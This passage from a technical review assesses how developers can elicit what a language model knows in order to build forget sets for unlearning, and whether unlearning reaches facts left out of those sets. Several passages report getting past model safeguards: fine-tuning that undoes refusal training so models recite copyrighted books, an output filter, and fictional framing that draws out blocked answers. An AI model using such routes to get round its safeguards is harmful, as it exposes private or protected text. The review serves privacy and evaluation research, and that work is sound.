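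Taken literally, the Qwen result means that the model knew 763 diseases and named them all. That is hard to believe, because Llama 3 3B, a smaller model, named 1,374 in response to the same prompt. More likely, Qwen kept repeating a limited set of names, and few appeared only once or twice. The method can't extrapolate without such rare names. The method's weights also alternate in sign, so positive and negative terms can cancel.

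Li and colleagues tested their estimates by hiding part of the theorem and disease data and predicting how many new items it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated beyond the visible sample by a factor of at most three, while the published totals extrapolate by a factor of a hundred. Li and colleagues chose that factor because the estimates level off at around t = 80, but the formula makes them level off regardless of the model's knowledge. With k = 8, for example, the weight on items seen once approaches 8 as t grows and never exceeds it.

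A bigger problem for unlearning is that the estimated total depends on how the developer asks. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature raised both the number of theorems that models named and the estimated total. Rewriting the prompt doesn't add to a model's knowledge, so KnowSum must be estimating what a particular prompt could eventually bring out.

KnowSum also needs an outside reference, which seldom exists for a private person. Without one, invented facts would inflate the estimate, because they often appear only once, as do real facts that the model rarely recalls. The consistency filter in CONFS would remove many of these inventions, but it would also remove the one-off answers that the estimate depends on.

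### Comparing two families of prompts

Another approach is to prompt the model in two very different ways and measure how much the results overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

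As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose direct questions about a person bring out 60 facts, and requests to complete unfinished biographies bring out 50. Thirty facts appear in both lists. The direct questions therefore found 30 of the 50 facts in the second list, or 60%, which suggests a total of

N = (60 × 50)/30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different facts, so about 20 are missing.

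This calculation assumes that a fact in one list is no more likely than any other fact to appear in the second. This is seldom true of a language model. A fact that occurred often in the training text will tend to come up however the developer asks, and an obscure one will tend to stay out of both lists. Suppose the model holds 100 facts, but the two families tend to elicit the same ones and share 45 instead of 30. The formula then gives an estimate of (60 × 50)/45, or about 67 facts. The combined list has 65, so it looks almost complete, although 35 facts are missing.

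The estimate can also be too high if the comparison fails to recognise the same fact in different words. It can vary widely between runs as well. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) repeatedly had GPT-4.1 mini state what it knew about the Babylonian king Hammurabi and counted exact matches between runs. One pair of runs produced 33 and 17 facts with three in common, which implies a total of 187. Another pair produced 40 and 14, with all 14 in common, which implies a total of 40. These runs used the same prompt rather than two separate families, but a calculation that varies this much for one model and one subject needs many repetitions before anyone relies on it.

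Families that really differ are hard to find. In the same study, runs that started from a different subject within ancient Babylon or used a higher temperature overlapped about as much as repeat runs with nothing changed. Switching the language of the prompt reduced the overlap sharply. Under a fairly strict test for similar meaning, 58% of the people, places and other named things matched between ordinary repeat runs, compared with 28% between languages after translation into English. Some of that drop comes from imperfect translation, but a second language is still a better candidate for an independent family than a new starting point or another temperature.

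### When new answers stop coming

The obvious stopping rule is to keep asking until the model adds nothing new. If 500 further answers contain no new fact, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of one appearing in the next answer is below about 0.6%, because if the chance were higher, at least one would probably have appeared already. This bound holds only for the same prompt and settings. Even at saturation, when this way of asking has stopped producing new facts, coverage (the share of the model's knowledge on the list) can be low, because facts that the prompt never brings out don't affect when saturation occurs.

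Giordano and Razniewski show the difference on a larger scale. They automated the search as a crawl, which starts by prompting the model to list every fact it has about one subject. Each person, place or other named thing in the answers becomes a subject for the next round, and the crawl ends when no subjects are left. They ran ten crawls about ancient Babylon with the same model, prompt and starting point, and with the temperature at zero. Each crawl ended on its own after about three hours, and the average crawl produced 11,671 facts.

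If running out of subjects meant running out of knowledge, the ten lists should have been nearly the same. Together they contained 53,320 different facts, and only 1,160 appeared in all ten. A typical crawl therefore had 22% of the combined total. The Good–Turing calculation applies here too, with crawls in place of single answers. There were 32,461 facts that appeared in just one crawl, and the ten crawls produced 116,708 facts counting repeats, so the estimate is

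32,461/116,708 = 28%

An eleventh crawl should add more than 3,000 facts that none of the others had, and then end just as they did.

Some of those would be old facts reworded, because only exact matches count as the same fact. To see how much this mattered, Giordano and Razniewski checked 20 named things that appeared in the first crawl but not the second. Five were in the second crawl under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". Ten were missing because the second crawl never reached the subject that had led to them in the first. Most of the rest were missing because a linking fact did not come up, or because the model had classified them differently. So rewording explains part of the variation, but much of it depends on which path the crawl took.

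Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the facts that differ between crawls are true, and a longer list can simply contain more invented ones. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout was still running and had produced 2.5 million supposed facts about ancient Babylon, most of them made up. Its subjects included the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947.

The most worrying result for privacy requests is that crawls overlapped less on obscure subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of named things with the most entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata at all. A private person asking for removal is more likely to resemble the second group, so a single search that ends naturally is least reliable for the people most likely to make privacy requests.

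Larger projects have not solved this by collecting more. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 extracting 100 million facts from GPT-4.1 without running out of subjects. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, all starting from the same subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Among the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in what the models know, though they also say that one pass brings out only a sample of what a model knows. Since early choices of subject determine which ones come later, the low overlap cannot show that a model knows nothing about the subjects it left out.

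Checking the articles against Wikipedia also shows why it is hard to separate memories from inventions at this scale. In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5%, which it neither supported nor contradicted, could be rare facts or plausible inventions.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), the newest of these tools, partly addresses the wording problem by merging different names for the same thing during the crawl. In runs on ancient Babylon with Llama 3.3 70B, merging reduced an average of 1,195 names to 662 separate things, which suggests how much apparent novelty can be renaming. About 78% of the merges that were checked were correct. The largest crawl, on Germany, ended on its own after 6.3 days with 223,237 facts.

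Giordano and colleagues call the result of a crawl a "lower bound" on what a model holds, because a different prompt may bring out something else. With Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, they collected 51,200 facts about San Francisco in English and 63,900 in Spanish. Some of the extra Spanish facts may be invented, but a developer who stopped when the English answers ran out could not have told whether they were.

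## Knowledge a model holds but does not produce

A language model can hold a fact and still leave it out of every list it writes, without deliberate concealment. Sometimes the model gives the right answer a very low probability. In other cases it produces the fact only in response to a particular cue, or later training has made it less likely to give the fact. More prompting helps with some of these causes and does almost nothing for others.

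### Ranking answers instead of writing them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, whether or not it would write them. They collect correct and plausible wrong answers to a question, give each a score, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

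A K of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, while random scores would give about 0.5.

The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output. One is the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another is the probability that the model replies "correct" when shown a proposed answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. After the model has processed a question and a candidate answer, the probe uses the activations to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

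The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for one question, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
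| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them puts the right answer first in three pairs, ranking by the model's own judgement does so in five, and ranking by the probe does so in all eight.

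Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions for each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it to the candidates.

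K was higher with the probe for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40%, and it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. They do not mean that 40% of the facts were hidden. The gap was small for Llama mainly because it was good at judging answers it was shown.

All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. In 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never answered correctly, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model had never generated it. Luck probably accounts for some of these cases, but if a question had 30 wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the true answer first only about 3% of the time. The share was 7.2% of all questions under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below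 1%.

A developer who asked the model one of these questions 1,000 times would never see the answer, so could not add it to the forget set. But the experiment used only one wording per question, and a different prompt might have produced the answer.

### The arithmetic of rare answers

If an answer has probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

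For p = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If a model held 100 facts that were each this improbable as the answer to their own question, 1,000 samples per question would bring out only nine or ten of them. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of samples needed for a chosen chance of success. For a 95% chance of seeing this answer, the number is

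k = log(0.05)/log(0.9999)

which is about 30,000.

In practice, the number of samples is much smaller. CONFS starts with five lists, so a fact that the model includes in one of every twenty lists has only a 23% chance of appearing in at least one of the five.

When researchers already have a text, they can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, did this for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. For overlapping passages, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. To rule out text that was merely predictable, they compared the results with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. A passage counted as memorized only if its probability was higher than that of any passage original to the newer book.

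By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Sampling would almost certainly never produce the least probable passages that passed such tests. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same 95% chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Estimates of the number of unseen items also miss such passages.

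Each of these probabilities is so small because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. A product of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.38 per token. If a better prompt raised that mean to 0.8, the passage would appear about once in 70,000 attempts, so changing the prompt can do far more to elicit the passage than repeating the same prompt.

### Text that needs its own opening

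The most effective cue for memorized wording is usually the text just before it. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), using 50,000 random passages of web text and three open-weight models. They gave each model the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability it assigned to the next 32. Longer openings made the true continuation more probable in all three models.

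Placing another document before the opening hardly affected passages that the model was already very likely to complete. Passages near the cut-off for counting as extractable, a probability of about one in nine million, often crossed it. More fell below the cut-off than rose above it, but some became extractable only with the extra document, so a test that uses the openings alone would miss them.

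Tests of verbatim memory give the model part of the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the 100 characters that come before the tested passage in a song or book. A publisher can do this with a novel, but someone trying to find out what a model holds about a private person will rarely have the documents the model learned from.

Whether a model can produce a fact may also depend on seeing the text that originally surrounded it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it when given the article text leading up to it. They then asked ordinary questions about the facts without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of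 them unless they reasoned first.

The scoring exaggerates this difference. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but counted as known only if the model passed all four, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. The preceding text may also have helped the model infer some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

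Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the encoded facts, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the first group but only 63.3% of the second. The scoring cannot explain this difference, because both groups were tested the same way. Facts about private people are again closer to the second group. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the article's wording and more natural ones, so paraphrasing a question may not help much.

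### Facts that work in one direction

A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters answered almost no reverse questions after training on facts in one direction. A change to the training data raised its success rate on those questions to 50%.

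This is a problem for procedures like CONFS, which start from a person's name. Suppose the only relevant sentence in the training data is "The informant in the harbour case was Jane Doe." If a developer requests everything about Jane Doe, the model has to recall this fact in reverse and may not produce it. The question "Who was the informant in the harbour case?" might elicit her name, but the developer would need to know about the case to ask it.

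The reverse fact may not be in the model at all. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on facts in one direction and found that ordinary next-token training gave close to 0% accuracy in the other. Training models to fill in hidden words did much better, reaching 86% with one model and 45% with another on facts about fictional celebrities. This worked only if the hidden words included the name that the reverse question would ask for. Otherwise, accuracy was 0% on every dataset where they ran this check.

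The models' activations for the two directions were also far apart, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent link between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the successful training probably added a second entry for each fact rather than producing one entry that works both ways. A forget set may therefore need to include both directions.

Calderon and colleagues instead take multiple-choice results as evidence that the link exists and the model fails to recall it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but when the questions were multiple choice, models did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Another explanation is that multiple choice lets the model work forwards. If it is shown Alice as a possible wife for Bob, it can recall that Alice's husband is Bob without having stored anything under Bob's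 name.

The reversal curse should matter less for people who appear in many documents than for someone mentioned in only one, because many documents are more likely to state a fact in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the curse to the order of words in training, and reports that models answered both kinds of question almost equally well after seeing facts in both orders.

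### Answers that later training blocks

After the initial training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. This can suppress memorized text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared the two stages using Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after this further training. They measured how much of a book the model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words, pooling 100 attempts at each passage. The earlier version reached 92%. Instruction training reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning the model on another author's novels then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

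Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of passages by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each test book, with no run longer than 26 words. It wrote new prose to fit the summaries instead of refusing, so counting refusals would not have revealed that it held more of the text. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, including one run of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning data contained none of these books, and the measurements excluded words copied from the summaries.

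To find out why fine-tuning had led the models to reproduce the text, Liu and colleagues repeated it with other material and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Novels by Virginia Woolf, now in the public domain, had about the same effect as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text the model has probably seen before reactivates its memory of other books. Novels and machine-written stories also differ in style, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of earlier exposure.

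The coverage figures include many short matches. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the reproduced words were in runs of only five to nine words. Short matches are weak evidence of memorization because predictable wording can also produce them. In Cooper and colleagues' test on ten-token Wikipedia passages, about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have come from predictable wording. Liu and colleagues checked their results against unrelated books, however, and found that chance matches were far less common. The longer runs are more convincing. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which is very hard to explain without memorization.

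An output filter also blocked some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, returning empty text and a notice that named the book the model had been about to recite. Someone who saved only the text of the replies would therefore record nothing for a book the model could reproduce.

### Which prompts help with which cause

Having the model reason before it answers can help with several of these problems, even when the developer does not know the missing fact. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

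*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With up to 100 samples per question, the models gave correct answers with reasoning on that they had missed with it off. In some tests, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest came mostly from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. A short list of these facts, with statements of the answer removed, produced most of the gain even with reasoning switched off. Prompting a model for related facts before asking for a particular one is therefore a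 sensible way to build a forget set. But when the reasoning contained false facts, the final answer was more likely to be false, so this approach may also add false facts to the set.

Reasoning models may not recall facts as well as they can unless explicitly told to think step by step. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without this instruction, and concluded that their default reasoning was not their best for recalling facts.

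| Method | What it can bring out | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same prompt | Answers that are uncommon but not extremely rare | The number of samples grows roughly as 1/p |
| Supplying the original opening | Memorized wording | Someone must have the text |
| Asking questions whose answer is the target's name | Facts learned in the opposite direction | Someone must guess what the fact is about |
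| Reasoning or recalling related facts first | Facts that a plain question does not reach | False steps can lead to false answers |
| Using a fictional framing | Answers that refusal training blocks | The model may invent details to fit the story |

Fine-tuning can release text that none of these prompts brings out, but it changes the model, and the developer must choose suitable training material.

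### Is a probe's ranking really knowledge?

One objection to *Inside-Out* is that ranking answers correctly is not the same as knowing them. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that technical work rarely considers what it means to attribute knowledge to a model, and *Beyond Questions* (2026) avoids the problem by judging knowledge only from outputs. K also does not account for how confident the score is. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked every pair correctly but gave its top answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

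The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts from its own training, because it was a simple linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions, and Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the test. It could still have learned a more general signal, such as whether an answer looks plausible. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticises earlier probe studies for using obviously false statements, such as one about zebras flying. *Inside-Out* used a harder test, with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. But for the 9% of questions where the model never generated the true answer, that answer came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so a probe might do well just by detecting invented names.

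Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested a related criticism, that probes mostly detect how hard a question is. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations generally did about as well as those trained on the model's own. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any difference. On questions where the models differed, probes trained on a model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

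This weakens the case for probes that compare different questions, but it applies less to *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for every candidate. A more direct test would be to give a second model the same questions and candidates and see whether a probe on its activations ranked the candidates equally well. If it did, the signal could be general plausibility or a fact that both models had learned.

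For unlearning, it matters more whether the information is still in the model than whether it counts as "knowledge". Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, a fact has not been removed if it helps a probe rank answers better than an informed guess would, even if the model never states it. This does not show that anyone could use the information.

Later studies support the general finding. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that simple models trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though a good estimate may come from inference rather than a stored figure. Calderon and colleagues found unexpressed facts without using probes. They suggest that much hidden knowledge may only need the right context to be expressed, which would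 make it less hidden than it appears from the 1,000 failed attempts. None of these studies repeats the *Inside-Out* experiment on larger models, so its 40% average still comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

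## What happens to facts left out of the forget set

An incomplete forget set matters because unlearning the facts in it does not always suppress the ones left out. In an experiment with planted facts about fictional authors, the omitted facts were not suppressed. In experiments on whole subjects, such as biosecurity, however, unlearning a small sample of the forget set was enough to suppress almost everything the test covered.

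### How unlearning one fact affects another

The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, and together these give the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small step in that direction:

θ′ = θ + η g_F

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g_F is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set F. For any other set of facts D, with gradient g_D, a small step changes the loss by about

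ΔL(D) ≈ η ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

The angle brackets mean the inner product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the forget set's gradient is (3, 4). One step raises the forget set's loss by 0.01 × (9 + 16), or 0.25. It also raises the loss on a fact with gradient (3, 1) by 0.13. The loss on a fact with gradient (4, −3) doesn't change, because 12 − 12 is zero.

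Kim and colleagues use this formula to predict whether unlearning some facts about a person will spread to others. The formula describes a single step, so they recalculate it at every step. Research on editing facts, rather than removing them, uses a similar measure. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients to predict whether changing one fact, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, will affect a related one, such as the language he speaks. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also treats a high cosine as a sign that two facts tend to change together. These measures don't help to find a fact missing from the forget set, because calculating its gradient requires the question and the answer.

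An update that made the model worse at everything would also make it worse at the omitted facts. To separate this general damage from real spread, Kim and colleagues subtract the change in loss on unrelated facts:

Targeted forgetting = ΔL(requested) − ΔL(unrelated)

Spread = ΔL(omitted) − ΔL(unrelated)

If g_r, g_o and g_u are the gradients for the requested facts, the omitted facts and unrelated facts about strangers, these two quantities are about η(‖g_r‖² − ⟨g_r, g_u⟩) and η(⟨g_r, g_o⟩ − ⟨g_r, g_u⟩). Spread is therefore close to zero when g_r overlaps with g_o about as much as it does with g_u.

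### Five requested facts and five omitted ones

To test this, Kim and colleagues chose 15 question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors and split each author's pairs into three groups of five. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two of the groups and held back the third, so the model never learned it. They also trained it on everything about the other 180 authors.

They then ran gradient ascent once on only the five requested facts per author and once on those facts plus the five never-learned ones. The second run covers the case where a person asks to remove details the model does not have. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps.

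| Answers | Before | Requested facts only | With never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Unrelated authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the requested answers ended 0.346 below the unrelated ones, while the omitted answers ended only 0.034 below them. This small gap was not consistent, since the omitted answers were slightly more probable than the unrelated ones after 24 steps. The omitted facts became much less probable, but so did facts about people the model had not been asked to forget.

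The gradients showed the same pattern. Targeted forgetting rose sharply during the run, while spread stayed near zero. Spread was also near zero when Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with three self-elicited forget sets.

The controlled test used one method and no retain set, and the model had learned each fact from a separate question-and-answer pair. Facts that a model learned from the same paragraph of a biography might overlap more.

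Kim and colleagues' main TOFU results also suggest that an edit can somewhat affect facts that are not on the list. The CONFS list matched 38% of the 400 planted pairs. Unlearning it by gradient ascent reduced the average probability of all the planted answers from 0.99 to 0.37, and of unrelated answers to 0.62. If the unmatched 62% had fallen only as far as the unrelated answers, they alone would have contributed about 0.39 to the average, and the matched answers would have had to fall to zero. Yet unlearning the complete planted list only reduced the average to 0.30. Partial matches among the missed pairs probably explain the additional drop. Making the word "Tehran" less probable in one answer may also lower the probability of a longer answer that contains it.

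### A perfect score with 62 facts left

Suppose a model holds 100 facts about someone and the developer's prompts bring out 38 of them, roughly the coverage CONFS achieved. If the edit suppresses all 38, it will look completely successful when tested with the same prompts. But the model can still produce the other 62 if forgetting did not spread to them.

More generally, let c be the coverage of the list and s the share of unlisted facts that the edit happens to suppress. If the edit suppresses everything on the list, the share of facts left is

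(1 − c)(1 − s)

With c at 0.38, this gives 62 facts when s is 0, about 47 when s is 0.25, and about 6 when s is 0.9. The repeated prompts return nothing in all three cases.

A developer could get a rough estimate of s by leaving some known facts off the list, for example by unlearning 30 of the 38, asking the model about the other eight, and then unlearning those too. Because the prompts brought out all eight, they would not be a random sample of what the model knows, and an edit may affect them differently from facts that the prompts missed.

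### The cost of listing facts the model never learned

Making the list longer is risky because many of the extra items may be made up. In Kim and colleagues' second run, including facts the model had never learned hardly changed the result for the requested answers, but it lowered the score for unrelated answers from 0.658 to 0.412. The score for the omitted answers fell to 0.382, so someone who did not check the unrelated answers might think the forgetting had successfully spread to the omitted ones.

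The formula shows where the damage comes from. The gradient of a mixed forget set is a weighted average of the gradients of its two parts, so the change in loss on unrelated facts also has two parts:

ΔL(unrelated) ≈ η [a⟨g_r, g_u⟩ + (1 − a)⟨g_n, g_u⟩]

Here a is the share of the set that the model has learned, and g_n is the gradient for the never-learned facts. Kim and colleagues found that ⟨g_n, g_u⟩ was far larger than ⟨g_r, g_u⟩ throughout the run. They reason that the model has no memory of a never-learned fact to erase, so the update changes weights that serve other purposes.

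The size of the gradient probably contributes as well. A model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the loss changes with that token's score at a rate of size 1 − p. This is 0.005 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.995, and 0.9 for an unfamiliar one with a probability of 0.1. Gradient ascent therefore at first pushes much harder on answers the model does not know.

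Self-elicited forget sets contain many items outside the planted facts. Kim and colleagues measured the share of these items in each set and the damage from unlearning them. The loss on unrelated facts was 0.45 before the edit.

| Forget set | Share outside the planted facts | Cosine between the gradients of those items and of unrelated facts | Rise in loss on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
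| RWKU-style templates | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The damage rises with the share of items that match no planted fact, although the three sets also differ in size and wording. These shares are probably too high, because the strict matching rule counts a fragment of a planted fact as a non-match. Even so, the set with the lowest share may consist largely of things the model never learned.

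Unlearning with a list of facts elicited from the model itself can still do less damage to non-target facts than unlearning with outside text. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent on an outside corpus reduced accuracy on both target and non-target facts, while using short facts written by the model made the edit more selective.

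### When a few examples suppress a whole subject

Experiments on hazardous knowledge seem to contradict the TOFU result. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material from Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model, using either the full forget set or a random 5% of it. The original model answered 64.7% of the test questions correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. With RMU, accuracy fell to 30.5% using the full set and 28.0% using the sample. With NPO, it fell to 25.9% and 27.5%. The sample therefore lowered accuracy about as much as the full set, provided that the training made more passes over the sample.

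Pal and colleagues suspected that the drop in accuracy was due to a few words. They had another language model pick out the words in the sample most relevant to biosecurity, and unlearning those words alone caused most of the drop. The edited models produced gibberish when given the start of an ordinary passage about the bacteria that cause urinary infections. They seem to have learned to respond this way to biology vocabulary, whether or not the text is dangerous.

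The way RMU works makes it likely to affect facts left out of the forget set. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe its random direction as flooding the model's internal signal with noise. The noise isn't tied to particular sentences, so other text that produces similar activations can also trigger it. When they replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers, Zephyr's scores on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, although the forget set contained only biology and cybersecurity text.

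How much unlearning affects facts outside the forget set depends on the method. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), models edited with NPO lost accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which were not in any forget set, while a model edited with RMU stayed close to the original. The effect also changes during training. *RippleBench* (2025) tracked accuracy on topics at increasing distances from the unlearned biology material. Accuracy fell steadily as RMU training continued, but with another method, ELM, it dropped sharply near the target and then partly recovered.

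Pal and colleagues expect a much weaker effect when the examples in a forget set have little in common. Results from WMDP, whose biosecurity texts share a technical vocabulary, are therefore a poor guide to privacy requests, where separate facts about a person may share only the person's name.

### Spread that depends on a name

A shared name can be enough, though, for unlearning to affect a fact outside the forget set. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) unlearned 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The forget set contained only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The retain set covered related topics but not the shuttle's earlier history.

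They then asked about that history, for example the year of the shuttle's first flight. They also tested the target facts with new kinds of questions: indirect questions that left out the name of the disaster, and reverse questions that gave the fact and asked what it referred to. They counted a target fact as known if the model gave it in response to any of several wordings.

| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Target facts, direct questions | Target facts, direct or indirect | Target facts, reverse questions |
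|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 0% | 4% | 80% | 100% |

Gradient difference also reduced general knowledge, from 86% to 64%, so part of its effect was general damage to the model. NPO and RMU left general knowledge almost unchanged, so their effect on the shuttle's history was forgetting that spread from the forget set.

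RMU suppressed facts that were not on the list, yet left every target fact available through reverse questions. Peleg and colleagues found that it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in unrelated questions, and ignored the word in lower case. A developer who tested the edit only with questions containing the name could wrongly conclude that it had removed everything about the shuttle, when the model could still answer which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

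This may also explain why Kim and colleagues saw no spread. Their controlled test had no retain set, so training didn't reward the model for distinguishing the target authors from other people. Peleg and colleagues used a retain set, so training rewarded their model for distinguishing it from the forget set. The model could do this easily by reacting to the shuttle's name, which appeared only in the forget set. No experiment has compared the two set-ups directly. They also differ in model, method and type of fact, and the Challenger figures cover only one topic.

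Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set effectively determines what a method makes a model forget. They added reverse questions to the forget set and facts about the shuttle's history to a more detailed retain set. With NPO, the share of target facts recovered by reverse questions then fell from 92% to zero. With RMU, it fell only from 100% to 96%.

### Common facts and derived text

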